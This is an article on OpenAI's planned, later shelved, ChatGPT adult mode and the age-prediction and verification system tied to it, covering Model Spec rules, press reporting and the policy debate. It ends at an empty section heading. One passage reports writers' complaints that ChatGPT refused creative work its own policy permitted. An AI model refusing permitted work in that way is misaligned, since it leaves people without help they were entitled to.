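# ChatGPT's age prediction and OpenAI's planned adult mode

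## OpenAI's plan for an adult mode and what became of it

OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it would let adults use ChatGPT to write erotica. Journalists, and soon OpenAI itself, called the planned setting "adult mode". OpenAI meant to launch it in December 2025, postponed it to early 2026, and shelved it in March 2026 without ever launching it.

OpenAI tied the adult mode to age prediction, a model that estimates from how someone uses an account whether that person is under 18. The company was already developing the model, with the stated purpose of protecting teenagers. The adult mode would let ChatGPT write things for adults that it had to keep from teenagers, so OpenAI needed a way to tell the two apart, and the birth date people enter at sign-up is easy to fake. OpenAI did release age prediction, starting in January 2026, and still runs it.

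How tight the tie was takes some sorting out, because OpenAI's executives, its written announcements and the press described it in different ways.

### What ChatGPT refused and what the mode would have added

OpenAI publishes the rules for its models' behaviour in a document called the Model Spec. The version dated October 27, 2025 divided restricted content into three tiers (OpenAI, 2025). The top tier contained only sexual content involving minors, which ChatGPT was never to produce. The middle tier included weapons instructions and other people's private data. The lowest tier, labelled "sensitive content", included erotica and extreme gore. ChatGPT was not to produce erotica on request, whether as text, sound or pictures, except in scientific, historical, news or artistic contexts. It could also translate or tidy up erotic text that the user had pasted in, on the reasoning that the user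 already had it.

OpenAI illustrated the rule with a request for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train. In the approved reply, the model declined to write the explicit part but wrote a story with plenty of sexual tension and no graphic detail. The model was supposed to give a direct biological answer to a blunt question about the mechanics of intercourse, and OpenAI marked a refusal there as an error. Adults therefore could not get explicit sexual writing as entertainment. Users had been asking for a "grown-up mode" since the first Model Spec of May 2024, and OpenAI wrote that it was exploring how to offer one.

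The adult mode would have lifted the restriction only for text, but this was not clear at first. The Independent's *ChatGPT will now let users make erotica*, written just after the announcement, said it was unclear which restrictions OpenAI meant to loosen, and recalled experts' fears about AI-made sexual images of people who had not consented. Five months later, in March 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported on the plans. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, which drew on that reporting, said users would have been able to have lewd conversations with ChatGPT but not to make explicit pictures, sound or video. An OpenAI spokeswoman called the result "smut rather than pornography", which Futurism took to mean the kind of writing found in romance novels. Futurism added that, according to her, ChatGPT would encourage users to look for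 relationships in the real world.

Leaving out pictures removed most of the worry about fake nudes, but OpenAI still needed to know its users' ages to determine who would be reading the text.

### Age prediction, age verification and age assurance

Age assurance covers every method of establishing how old someone is. *ISO/IEC 27566-1*, from the children's-rights charity 5Rights Foundation, lists the approaches included in the international standard of the same name: age verification, age estimation and age inference. Verification requires proof from the person, estimation uses something like a photograph of the face, and inference uses behaviour.

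"Age prediction" is OpenAI's name for what the standard calls inference. Biometric Update's trade press article *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube’s* put it in the same category as YouTube's system and complained that OpenAI had added another term to a field that was trying to settle its vocabulary. The model works in the background, guessing a user's age from signals such as the hours when they are active, and the user doesn't have to do anything.

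Age verification is separate from age prediction, and an outside company, Persona, carries it out for OpenAI. Depending on the country, the user takes a live selfie, uploads a government ID, or does both. According to OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, if the model mistakes an adult for a minor, the account gets the restricted version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The adult can then verify with Persona, after which OpenAI stops running prediction on the account. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?* says that in some places the law requires users to verify before they continue using the service.

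Proof of age need not be proof of identity. AVPA, the trade association of age-check companies, defines it as evidence that someone has reached a given age, which need not include their name or even their date of birth. Verification can also involve prediction, since Persona can only estimate age from a selfie alone. According to OpenAI's help page, the company receives either a date of birth or "an age prediction" from the check. The distinction still matters because a verified adult has done something to show their age, while a predicted adult is only someone a statistical model did not classify as a teenager.

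### What OpenAI said and what the press added

OpenAI's rules for other developers' ChatGPT apps were an early sign that it would make adult material wait for age checks. The company opened ChatGPT to these apps at DevDay, its yearly event for software developers, earlier in October 2025. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Goes All-In on Vibe Coding* noted that the apps had to suit a general audience, including users aged 13 to 17, and that support for "mature (18+) experiences" would come once "appropriate age verification and controls are in place". These rules came before OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced erotica from ChatGPT itself.

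That condition has lasted longer than the adult mode. OpenAI now calls the apps plugins, and in November 2026 its *Plugin guidelines* still contained the same promise, word for word. By then, age prediction and the Persona check had both been live for ChatGPT's consumer users for more than nine months. The guidelines don't make clear whether OpenAI considers the present checks inadequate for this purpose or nobody has revisited the sentence.

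Altman's announcement followed on October 14, 2025, in a post on X that was mostly about other changes to ChatGPT. He wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of caution over mental health, that it had since mitigated the serious problems, and that a version with a warmer personality would arrive within weeks. He added that in December, "as we roll out age-gating more fully", OpenAI would allow more, "like erotica for verified adults", and this was the statement that made the news.

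The word "as" in Altman's statement can be read as giving a date or setting a condition. eWeek's *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Yet Again* later paraphrased him as having promised a fuller age gate before the launch, which is a stronger claim than the one he made. The word "verified" is clearer, since it refers to users who have shown their age and, on its face, excludes adults whose age a model has only guessed.

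The post surprised people, partly because Altman had said in an August podcast that he was proud of OpenAI for resisting temptations such as a "sex bot avatar". *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that he answered critics by comparing the policy to the treatment of R-rated films, with precautions for the young and leeway for adults. He also protested that erotica had been just one example of a wider freedom, according to *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'* (Nolan, 2025). In a reply included in the same article, OpenAI linked age prediction with ways for adults to prove their age and unlock adult capabilities, a firmer connection than Altman had made in his post.

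On December 11, 2025, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters at a briefing on a new model, GPT-5.2, that she expected the adult mode in the first quarter of 2026. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT plans to launch adult mode in early 2026* reported that OpenAI wanted to get better at age prediction first. The company was still in the early stages of testing the age-prediction model in some countries, to see whether it could identify teenagers without mistaking adults for them.

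Simo's two conditions are in tension. A model that treats every doubtful account as a teenager's will catch nearly all the teenagers but annoy many adults, while a model tuned to spare adults will let more teenagers through. OpenAI could not meet both conditions just by adjusting the model's strictness, so it needed a model that was good at telling teenagers from adults.

OpenAI's account of the adult mode also shifted between October and December, which drew little comment. Altman had spoken of verified adults, and Simo made the launch depend on age prediction. The two are compatible, since prediction can sort all users and verification can restore access for adults misclassified as minors. But they leave unclear whether an account that the model classified as an adult's could have opened the adult mode without a selfie or ID. Press reports differed on this. Reuters' *OpenAI rolls out age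 prediction on ChatGPT* (2026) described the coming material as meant for users who verify their age, whereas The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) described an approach that relied on prediction in place of hard identity checks. Under the second arrangement, every teenager whom the model misclassified as an adult would have had access to erotica.

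OpenAI said much less about adult mode in its written announcements about age prediction. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), published one week after Simo's briefing, is entirely about protecting teenagers. It says that OpenAI was in the early stages of rolling out its age prediction model, that accounts of uncertain age would get the under-18 version, and that adults would have ways to verify their age.

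OpenAI's main announcement, *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), appeared on January 20, 2026. One sentence in it concerns adults, saying that age prediction also "enables us to treat adults like adults" and to let them use OpenAI's tools as they want "within the bounds of safety". This was close to the slogan Altman used when he announced erotica the previous October, and anyone who had followed the story would have recognised it. Yet the post never mentions an adult mode or erotica. The only sexual content it mentions is the sexual and romantic role play that OpenAI intends to keep from teenagers.

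Reuters linked age prediction to adult mode that week. Its report opened with OpenAI rolling out age prediction "as the artificial intelligence startup prepares to allow adult content", and went on to cite Simo and Altman. The link was fair, since Simo had said explicitly less than six weeks earlier that age prediction had to improve before adult mode could launch. But the wording was Reuters' own, and accounts that repeat it as OpenAI's stated purpose for the January rollout are misleading.

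The adult mode needed age prediction, but OpenAI could drop the mode and keep the age prediction model because the model also had a purpose without it. Gizmodo had already connected OpenAI's new age tools to a lawsuit by the family of a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT.

### From the announcement to the present

The main dates run as follows.

- October 14, 2025: Altman announces erotica for verified adults, to come in December.
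- December 11, 2025: Simo gives the first quarter of 2026 as the new target.
- January 20, 2026: OpenAI announces the rollout of age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans, with the European Union to follow in the coming weeks.
- Early March 2026: OpenAI postpones the adult mode again and names no new date. The journalist Alex Heath broke the news, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'*, and the company said that it still wanted to release the mode.
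- March 25, 2026: The Financial Times reports that OpenAI has shelved the mode indefinitely.

By this count, which matches The Next Web's, OpenAI postponed adult mode twice and then shelved it. Engadget reported "a handful" of delays and gave the start of 2026 as the original target, but Altman's post had said December.

OpenAI put the adult mode on indefinite hold without ruling it out. It confirmed the hold to the Financial Times, as Android Authority noted, and said that it wanted to do research before making a product decision. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) described OpenAI as "nixing" the plan, and The Next Web called the feature "ultimately abandoned", but "shelved" is more accurate.

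Nothing since then suggests that the mode is close. In August 2026 OpenAI named the restricted version for minors ChatGPT for Teens and began moving every user it detected as under 18 into it. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) described a chatbot that does not use romantic language with them or imply that it has feelings. On September 6, *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (Crítica, 2026), an article in a Brazilian newspaper, reported that the adult mode still had no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted requests for erotic content. In late November, OpenAI's help page on age prediction listed only one use for the system, deciding which accounts belong in ChatGPT for Teens, and did not mention an adult mode.

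## How ChatGPT decides whether an account belongs to an adult

Suppose a 30-year-old maths teacher opens a ChatGPT account and uses it most afternoons to prepare algebra lessons. OpenAI's first evidence of her age is the date of birth she enters. If that date had made her 13 to 17, OpenAI would have put her straight into the teen experience, its restricted version of ChatGPT for minors (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). An adult date of birth is weaker evidence, because a 14-year-old can enter one too. OpenAI therefore also runs its age-prediction model, and can restrict an account whatever date of birth the user entered.

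### The signals

In January 2026 OpenAI listed four signals: how long the account has existed, the hours when its owner is usually active, patterns of use over time, and the stated age. Its help page also mentions the general topics that someone talks about. The blogger jayrtaylor copied out an earlier version of the page in *Now ChatGPT is Implementing "Age Verification"*, and OpenAI's two examples there were topics and times of day, so topics were not a later addition. OpenAI updated the page again in October. A report on that update by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *OpenAI为ChatGPT新增自动年龄检测，未满18岁用户将自动开启青少年模式* (2026), also lists how often someone uses the account.

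OpenAI has not explained how any of these signals bear on age. Presumably, homework questions and no activity during school hours suggest a student, but a teacher who asks about algebra every afternoon could look much the same. The age of the account is also limited evidence, because ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and someone who signed up then at 13 could still be 17 now.

A new account gives the model almost no information for estimating the user's age. OpenAI has not said how many prompts the model needs to make a reliable estimate, a question one reader raised in a comment under Biometric Update's article on the rollout.

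### The estimate and the rule for doubtful cases

Models that sort people into two groups usually produce a score, and the operator chooses a threshold. Here the score would indicate how likely an account is to belong to a minor, and OpenAI would treat every account above the threshold as a minor's. OpenAI has not confirmed that its model works this way, but its rule for doubtful cases requires some measure of confidence.

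Four months before the rollout, OpenAI wrote in *Building towards age prediction* (2025) that if it was not confident about someone's age, or had incomplete information, it would "default to the under-18 experience". This amounts to a threshold below 0.5 on a scale from 0 (adult) to 1 (minor), so an account that probably belongs to an adult, but might well belong to a teenager, gets the restrictions. A lower threshold reduces the miss rate, which is the share of minors whom the system treats as adults, but raises the false alarm rate, which is the share of adults whom it treats as minors. During the rollout, TechRadar reported in *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* that some adults had ended up in the restricted version.

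The wording has since become looser. In January 2026 OpenAI wrote that in doubtful cases it would default to "a safer experience", which need not mean the full set of teen restrictions. OpenAI does not restate the rule on the November help page, but the trigger it describes there is still cautious, since an account can move when a new prediction suggests that the user "may be" under 18.

It is unclear how strictly OpenAI applies the rule. Every new account has incomplete information, so applying the rule literally would put the teacher in the teen experience on her first day and keep her there until the model had enough evidence. OpenAI doesn't appear to do this for every account. Its help page describes people who used the adult version first and moved to the teen version after an updated prediction, so at least some accounts start on the adult version while the model is still collecting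 evidence.

OpenAI also limits the system to "eligible" accounts but doesn't define the word on the help page. It announced age prediction for consumer plans only. Schools and employers that run their own ChatGPT workspaces can set content safeguards for all their members, according to OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT*.

### What a restricted account loses

If the model classifies the teacher as a minor, ChatGPT becomes more cautious about graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, and content that promotes extreme beauty standards, unhealthy dieting or body shaming. It also restricts sexual, romantic and violent role play, the restriction most closely related to the planned adult mode. In January OpenAI also listed depictions of self-harm. The examples on the November help page don't include self-harm, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have loosened this restriction, since in August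 it still listed self-harm among the areas where teenagers get extra protection.

Much of this works through a setting called "Reduce sensitive content", which is on by default for teen accounts. Teenagers cannot turn it off, but a parent who has linked their account to the teenager's may be able to. OpenAI says that other teen protections can still apply if the setting is off, and warns that the setting makes unsuitable replies less likely but may not block all of them.

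The teen experience also has no ads, while adults on the free tier and the cheap Go subscription may see them, according to OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections*. OpenAI can therefore lose some advertising revenue when it mistakes an adult with a free account for a teen, which gives the company a small commercial reason to avoid that mistake.

Before age prediction, these restrictions applied only to users OpenAI already knew were minors. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for GPT-5.2, describes internal tests in which the faster version of the model refused fewer requests for sexualised text than before. OpenAI found that this made no material difference for known minors, because their existing protections held. It added separate safeguards to ChatGPT for everyone else, a group that included teenagers who had given a false date of birth until age prediction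 could identify them.

An adult account is thus an account without the teen restrictions, and it never came with erotica.

### The notice and the check

When an updated prediction moves an account into the teen experience, the owner gets an email and a prompt in ChatGPT to verify their age. The account stays active even if they ignore both messages. They can see their age category in the settings but can't edit their date of birth there.

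To remove the restrictions, she selects "Verify age" and goes through Persona's check with a selfie, an ID or both. The ID must be valid and show her full name, date of birth and a clear photo of her face, but she may cover the document number. Persona reads the date of birth and compares the photo with her selfie. According to OpenAI, someone who cannot take a selfie can use an ID.

OpenAI says it never receives the selfie or the ID, and that Persona deletes them within seven days of the check. Under its privacy policy, OpenAI stores the date of birth or age prediction that Persona sends back. Earlier in the year, TechRound described the result as a date of birth or a confirmation that the person is 18 or older. In both versions, OpenAI can store an exact date of birth even though it only needs to know whether the person is an adult.

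If Persona confirms that the teacher is an adult, ChatGPT lifts the teen protections, sometimes after a short delay. If the check indicates a minor, ChatGPT may keep or restore the protections. ChatGPT stops predicting age for verified accounts, which OpenAI presents as an option for people who don't want their age guessed from their behaviour. But this also means ChatGPT no longer checks for a change of user, so if the teacher's 12-year-old son later borrows her account, he gets the adult version.

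OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* says that teenagers also leave the restricted version when they turn 18 and their accounts automatically become adult accounts, a change the company is introducing gradually. The user and any linked parent get a notice about a week ahead, and parental controls end when the account changes. OpenAI says only that it uses "age-related information" to decide when someone has turned 18. If that information includes an unverified date of birth, a boy who claimed to be 16 when he was 14 could get an adult account at 16.

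If ChatGPT mistakes a teenager for an adult, the teenager can correct it by showing through Persona's check that he is still under 18. His parents cannot do this for him. An earlier version of OpenAI's page also described an "I'm under 18" option that started the check when the account switched from teen to adult. OpenAI now tells teenagers to verify if the option is available, but one who prefers an account without the restrictions has little reason to look for it.

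### What changed between January and November 2026

In January, OpenAI wrote that people wrongly placed in the under-18 version would "always have a fast, simple way to confirm their age" with a selfie. By late November, it was telling users that the availability of verification "varies by account". Adults can still verify at any time if an updated prediction moved them out of the adult version. Everyone else has to check whether the option appears in their settings. So the teacher can verify her age if she was moved out of the adult version, but she may not be able to if her account was in the under-18 version from the start.

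Because of a temporary fault, the phone apps show the "Verify age" button even to people who are not eligible, so OpenAI advises users to open the verification page in a web browser and see whether Persona's process starts. OpenAI does not explain why some accounts are ineligible. The restriction may be recent, because IT之家, summarising the page as it stood on October 7, wrote that users misjudged as teenagers could apply for verification and mentioned no limit on who could do so.

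OpenAI also now says that its age predictions can change over time. In January it said it would keep refining the model, but it did not explain how this could affect someone already using the adult version. Adults can make their category permanent only by verifying their age. Those who have not verified can now lose the adult version after months of normal use, because the model has been updated or their habits have changed.

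What Persona may ask for has changed less. The January announcement mentioned only a selfie, but the early help page that jayrtaylor copied already said some countries might require a selfie, an ID or both. The November page names Italy as a country where Persona may ask for both, but OpenAI doesn't explain why. It says the same seven-day deletion period and exemption from further age prediction apply there.

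### What OpenAI has not published

OpenAI has described the model's inputs and what happens after a prediction, but has said very little about how the model makes predictions. It has not disclosed what type of model it uses, how much weight each signal carries, or how often it makes a new prediction for the same account.

OpenAI also has not said how it knows the true ages of the people whose accounts it used to train the model. A model of this kind learns from examples labelled with the right answer, and OpenAI has no perfect source of labels. Stated ages are plentiful, but some teenagers lie about theirs, and those are the people the model has to find. Results from Persona are more reliable, but they come mostly from people who had a reason to verify, such as adults the model had misclassified. A model trained on either group could be accurate on its training data but less accurate on ChatGPT's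 users as a whole. OpenAI wrote that the rollout was helping it learn which signals improve accuracy, but it did not say what it was measuring accuracy against.

OpenAI has published neither the threshold nor the two error rates, so outsiders know which way the company leans in doubtful cases, but not how strongly, or how many teenagers the system still classifies as adults.

### Two possible gates for an adult mode

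OpenAI never publicly settled who would count as an adult for the adult mode. It could have opened the mode to every account that the age prediction model classified as an adult's, keeping Persona's check for adults the model had misclassified. Or it could have required everyone who wanted the mode to pass the check first.

A 16-year-old whom the age-prediction model takes for an adult would get into adult mode if access depended on prediction alone, but if it required verification, he would still have to get past Persona, perhaps by looking old enough on camera. Requiring verification would therefore make the number of minors who could reach erotica depend mostly on the reliability of Persona's check rather than on the model's miss rate. The drawback is that every adult who wants the mode would have to hand over a selfie or an ID, including the large majority whom the model would have classified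 correctly.

Altman promised the second design when he wrote of "erotica for verified adults". OpenAI's earlier plan was less definite. In September 2025 the company wrote that it would give adults ways to prove their age "to unlock adult capabilities". That phrase ends the sentence about doubtful cases, so it may refer only to adults whom the model could not confidently identify as adults, rather than to all adults.

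Simo's remarks in December suggest that OpenAI would use age prediction to control access to adult mode. She said the launch would wait until age prediction had improved, but a system that admitted only verified adults would not need age prediction. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s adult mode is coming* took her to mean that AI would infer users' ages before granting access to mature content. OpenAI handles everything else it offers adults on ChatGPT this way, giving them the adult experience by default without asking for proof.

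Her condition doesn't rule out verification, however. OpenAI may have wanted the teen protections to work well before it loosened restrictions for adults. It may also have planned to use both methods, with prediction keeping likely teenagers away from the setting and Persona checking anyone who asked to turn it on. *OpenAI rolls out age checks ahead of ChatGPT adult mode* (Salivio, 2026) described a similar combination, an opt-in mode for verified adults whose launch still depended on the accuracy of age prediction. eWeek also reported that users would have to go to their settings and verify their age, but neither report amounts to a commitment by OpenAI.

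In February 2026, Android Authority found text in ChatGPT's Android app for an upcoming setting called "Naughty chats", which would let ChatGPT use "spicier, adult-themed language" when the user asked for it. The text limited the setting to users aged 18 and over and included the note "some settings require age verification". The note's placement suggests that "Naughty chats" was one of those settings, but the wording is not explicit, and companies often change or drop such text before a feature launches.

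Journalists covering the system's errors assumed that adult mode would open to anyone the system predicted was an adult. Engadget, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the system had at one point misclassified about 12 percent of minors as adults, and concluded that millions of them could have reached erotic chats. That follows only if predicted adults needed no further proof of age. Engadget also called the system "age verification technology", which blurs the difference between predicting age and verifying it. OpenAI reportedly replied that its prediction algorithm performed to industry standards and that no such system is foolproof. If it had decided to verify everyone's age, it could have replied that a wrong prediction would not have let a minor in. The lack of such a reply is only weak evidence that OpenAI planned to rely on prediction, because the article may not have included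 its full response.

OpenAI's current verification process would not work for an adult mode limited to verified users. OpenAI built it mainly to let people appeal when the age prediction model has restricted their accounts. It hides the "Verify age" option from accounts it already identifies as belonging to someone 18 or older, whose owners would need that option to open the adult mode.

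## OpenAI's case for giving adults more once minors are set apart

OpenAI argued for treating adults and teenagers differently a month before Altman announced plans to allow erotica. Altman (2025) wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* on September 16 that three of the company's principles conflict: keeping conversations private, letting people use ChatGPT as they want, and protecting teenagers.

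Altman first argued that because people tell ChatGPT the sort of thing they would tell a doctor or a lawyer, the law should protect those conversations in a similar way, with exceptions for dangers such as threats to someone's life. He wrote that OpenAI internally used the phrase "Treat our adult users like adults" to mean giving them as much freedom as possible without causing harm or limiting anyone else's freedom. For teenagers, he ranked safety above both privacy and freedom.

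In the essay, Altman wrote that ChatGPT should not flirt much by default but should do so if an adult asks. It should not flirt with teenagers, even if they ask. This is the closest the essay comes to mentioning erotica.

### The trouble with one rule for everyone

In Altman's other example, a novelist asks ChatGPT for help with a chapter in which a character kills himself. Altman thinks ChatGPT should help, although by default it should not give instructions for suicide. If a 15-year-old asks for the same chapter, he wants ChatGPT to decline, presumably because the teenager might be writing about their own life.

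As long as ChatGPT can't tell an adult novelist from a boy, it has to give them the same answer, and a rule strict enough to protect him is too strict for her. Once OpenAI knows who is an adult, it can be stricter with him and freer with her. OpenAI's Teen Safety Blueprint, a policy document, states the principle as treating teens like teens and adults like adults.

This argument assumes that a company should have a good reason before it stops adults from writing something legal, and that protecting minors is the main reason for this ban. People can accept both premises without thinking erotica is valuable. OpenAI also places the burden of proof on restrictions in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), where it wrote that it limits intellectual freedom only where it believes a rule is necessary for the broad range of people who use its models. That range starts at age 13, so a single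 rule for everyone has to suit 13-year-olds too. OpenAI published the post on March 25, 2026, the day the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved the adult mode.

Altman wrote that OpenAI might ask for an ID in some cases or countries. He called this "a privacy compromise for adults" and judged it worthwhile, but acknowledged that not everyone would agree.

### From "not safe for work" to a grown-up mode

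By then OpenAI had been considering erotica for more than a year. Its first Model Spec, announced in May 2024, banned "not safe for work" content regardless of the user's age. The document listed the ban among its rules, next to complying with the law and protecting people's privacy, and separately from the default behaviours. Brown (2024) reported in the magazine Reason that the ban covered anything out of place in a professional conversation, which could include erotica, extreme gore, slurs and unsolicited profanity.

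OpenAI raised the subject of age in its commentary on the rule. Windows Central's *OpenAI exploring options for porn and NSFW content* quotes the company as exploring whether it could responsibly provide such material "in age-appropriate contexts". Joanne Jang, who worked on the Model Spec, told NPR that illegal content and deepfakes would stay off limits, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI considers letting users create AI-generated porn*.

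In the Model Spec of February 12, 2025, OpenAI rewrote the rule, which still covered erotica and gore but no longer mentioned swearing (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI now treated swearing as a matter of style, so a user who asked for a realistic pirate would get one who swore. Erotica stayed at the "platform" level, so neither users nor developers could override the rule. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI promised freedom to create "without arbitrary restrictions" alongside guardrails against real harm. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* reported Jang's view that one set of behaviour standards could not please everyone.

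The February rule made an exception for "scientific, historical, news, creative or other contexts". The word "creative" caused confusion because every story is creative. OpenAI marked the explicit version of its train story as a violation, so the exception can't have covered erotic fiction in general. Yet Fortune (2025) reported on October 19 that the February guidelines had permitted written erotica in appropriate contexts, as part of what OpenAI called a move away from "AI paternalism". By late October OpenAI had changed "creative" to "artistic", which sounds narrower but still leaves it largely unclear which erotic stories are allowed.

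A change to OpenAI's Model Spec also made an adult mode easier to build. On September 12, 2025, four days before Altman's essay, OpenAI split the top level of authority into "root" and "system" rules, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Root rules hold in every conversation, while OpenAI can override system rules with a message to the model. In the October 27 version, OpenAI (2025) gave the user's age as an example of why it might vary rules at the system level. The ban on erotica was a system rule, whereas the neighbouring rules on dangerous information, extremist propaganda and hateful content were root rules. OpenAI could therefore lift the ban on erotica for adults without rewriting the Model Spec, though users and developers still could not lift it themselves.

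OpenAI then tightened the Model Spec's rules for teenagers. In December 2025 it added its Under-18 Principles, saying that teenagers have different developmental needs from adults. The principles prohibit sexualised role play, among other things. In August 2026 OpenAI clarified how ChatGPT should relate to teenagers.

The current version of the Model Spec dates from October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a reorganisation around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. OpenAI has so far introduced the restrictions on teenagers that it argued for, but it has not given adults the erotica that the same argument was meant to justify.

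### The "moral police" post

Critics of Altman's October 14 announcement included the billionaire Mark Cuban and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports that Altman replied on X that OpenAI is "not the elected moral police of the world". In the same October 15 post, he called people's freedom to use AI as they want "an important part of our mission", according to The Daily Beast.

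The same post also made the comparison to R-rated films. American cinemas admit children under 17 to these only with a parent or adult guardian, but few people think studios should stop making them. Critics who accept explicit films and novels for adults therefore have to explain why the same material is unacceptable when a chatbot writes it.

One possible answer to Altman's comparison with films is that ChatGPT writes new text for each user, while a film is the same for everyone and a ratings board can watch it before release. A user can also keep an erotic conversation going for months. The comparison therefore suits a short story better than role play, and the planned mode would reportedly have allowed lewd conversations as well as stories.

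OpenAI would also have kept deciding what adults could write. In the Model Spec's commentary on a grown-up mode, it drew "a hard line" against sexual deepfakes and revenge porn. This is consistent with Altman's principle because such material hurts other people. His claim is narrower than his slogan suggests, since he argues only that OpenAI should not forbid adults something merely because others disapprove of it.

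### What adult users asked for

Some adults had been pressing for this on OpenAI's developer forum. In *OpenAI updated model spec today are we getting NSFW ChatGPT?*, a thread from February 2025, one user quoted the new rule and asked whether ChatGPT could now write such material. Another thought the quotation plainly meant no, but conceded the point after being told to read the whole sentence. According to a topic list on the forum, the thread drew more than 94,000 views, while the other threads listed had fewer than 1,500 each. Views are a crude measure of demand, though, since many visitors may just have wanted to know the answer, and the thread had only 18 replies.

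Writers also complained that ChatGPT refused work that the rules allowed. One thread was titled *OpenAI: The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No.*, and the rest of the title demanded an "Age-Verified Adult Mode". So at least some people who wanted erotica were willing to accept an age check to get it. A participant who was looking forward to the December launch reported getting an answer from GPT-5 that ruled out ever allowing explicit content, despite Altman's post. A chatbot's answer is poor evidence of its maker's plans, but the participant reasonably went on to ask what OpenAI counts as erotica.

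The policy never allowed explicit scenes, but its treatment of tame ones changed. In February 2025, OpenAI approved "Sorry, I can't help with that" as an alternative to the non-graphic train story, so ChatGPT could refuse to write a tame love scene without breaking the rules. In September, OpenAI adopted a style it calls safe completion, which is supposed to make the model more helpful near its limits, and the October version of the policy dropped the "Sorry" reply from the approved answers. These changes gave writers better grounds for complaint when ChatGPT refused a tame scene outright. OpenAI acknowledges in the Model Spec that its released models do not yet fully follow it.

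Jessica Ji, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Fortune that the very public announcement made her think OpenAI was trying to show these users it had heard them.

### The commercial motive

Altman argued from principle, but reporters also saw a business reason. On October 17, Fortune (2025) described OpenAI as the latest company to try to profit from sexualised AI. According to the article, sexual content had been one of the main attractions of AI tools since 2022, and the companies that embraced it early had run into legal trouble and harmful abuse.

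Altman had acknowledged part of the attraction in an August podcast, which 404 Media revisited. He had brought up the "sex bot avatar", and when the interviewer, Cleo Abram, said such a feature would probably increase the time people spent on ChatGPT, he replied, "Apparently, it does."

An avatar is a different product from written erotica, and Altman's remark about time spent does not show that he announced erotica to make money. A commercial motive would not make the argument about adult freedom wrong either. It matters more for the age gate, because OpenAI itself decides how strict the gate should be and may lose customers if it wrongly keeps adults out.

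In its March 2026 post, OpenAI says it intends to optimise ChatGPT's responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that does the user no good. This commitment covers how the model answers, but not which features OpenAI should offer or to whom.

### What the argument takes for granted

OpenAI can treat adults and minors differently only if it can tell them apart reliably enough. When Altman wrote his essay, the company was still building the system to do this, and he did not say how accurate it had to be.

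Whether imperfect age prediction protects minors better than a single rule for everyone depends on how OpenAI uses it. If OpenAI only moves suspected teenagers into a stricter ChatGPT, even a mediocre system can help, because the teenagers it misses keep the version they already had. With an adult mode, minors wrongly treated as adults would have access to erotica that OpenAI previously withheld from everyone, leaving them less protected than under the single rule. Sorting by age would then serve both adults and minors only if few enough minors were treated as adults.

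The argument also assumes that age is the difference that matters. But an adult who is planning suicide can present the plan as fiction just as a teenager can, and an ID check would not distinguish her from a novelist. Altman recognised this in October, when he wrote that the new freedoms would not apply across the board and that OpenAI would treat users in mental health crises "very differently" from others, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI's Sam Altman clarifies "adult model" plans amid erotica backlash*. That requires OpenAI to identify users in crisis as well as minors, but a user's mental health can change within days, and no document proves it.

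OpenAI addressed part of the problem with rules that apply at any age. The October 27 version of its Model Spec extended the guidance on self-harm to signs of delusions and mania, and added a root-level section that discourages the model from fostering isolation or emotional reliance on it. No one can override root rules in a conversation, so a verified adult could not have turned that section off. OpenAI's position was therefore more cautious than "treat adults like adults" suggests, but its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, a panel of outside advisers, still opposed adult mode.

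When ChatGPT for Teens came out, the journalist Mike Elgan attacked the same assumption from the other side. In *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (2026), he argued that the teen version amounts to an admission that OpenAI is choosing to leave harmful features on for adults, since it can switch them off for teenagers. He thinks OpenAI leaves them on because they are profitable.

Elgan's argument is stronger for some features than for others. Explicit fiction has long had age limits, and an adult can want it without being harmed by it. It is harder to see why a chatbot's hints that it has feelings for the user, which the teen version has to avoid, should become harmless at 18. Altman could reply that adults are entitled to take the risk, but that would not show that the risk is smaller for them.

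## The objection that minors would get through

Soon after Altman announced erotica for verified adults, the investor Mark Cuban told him on X that the plan would backfire. Cuban wrote that no parent would trust "that their kids can't get through your age gating", and that parents would move their children to other chatbots. Roytburg (2025) took this to mean that parents and school districts would block ChatGPT before testing its safeguards (*Mark Cuban warns that OpenAI’s new plan to allow adults-only erotica*).

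Cuban could be right about parents even if the age gate worked well, because they can't inspect it and OpenAI publishes no error rates. They would have to take the company's word that it works. Other critics thought some minors would reach erotic chats whatever OpenAI built.

### Critics outside OpenAI

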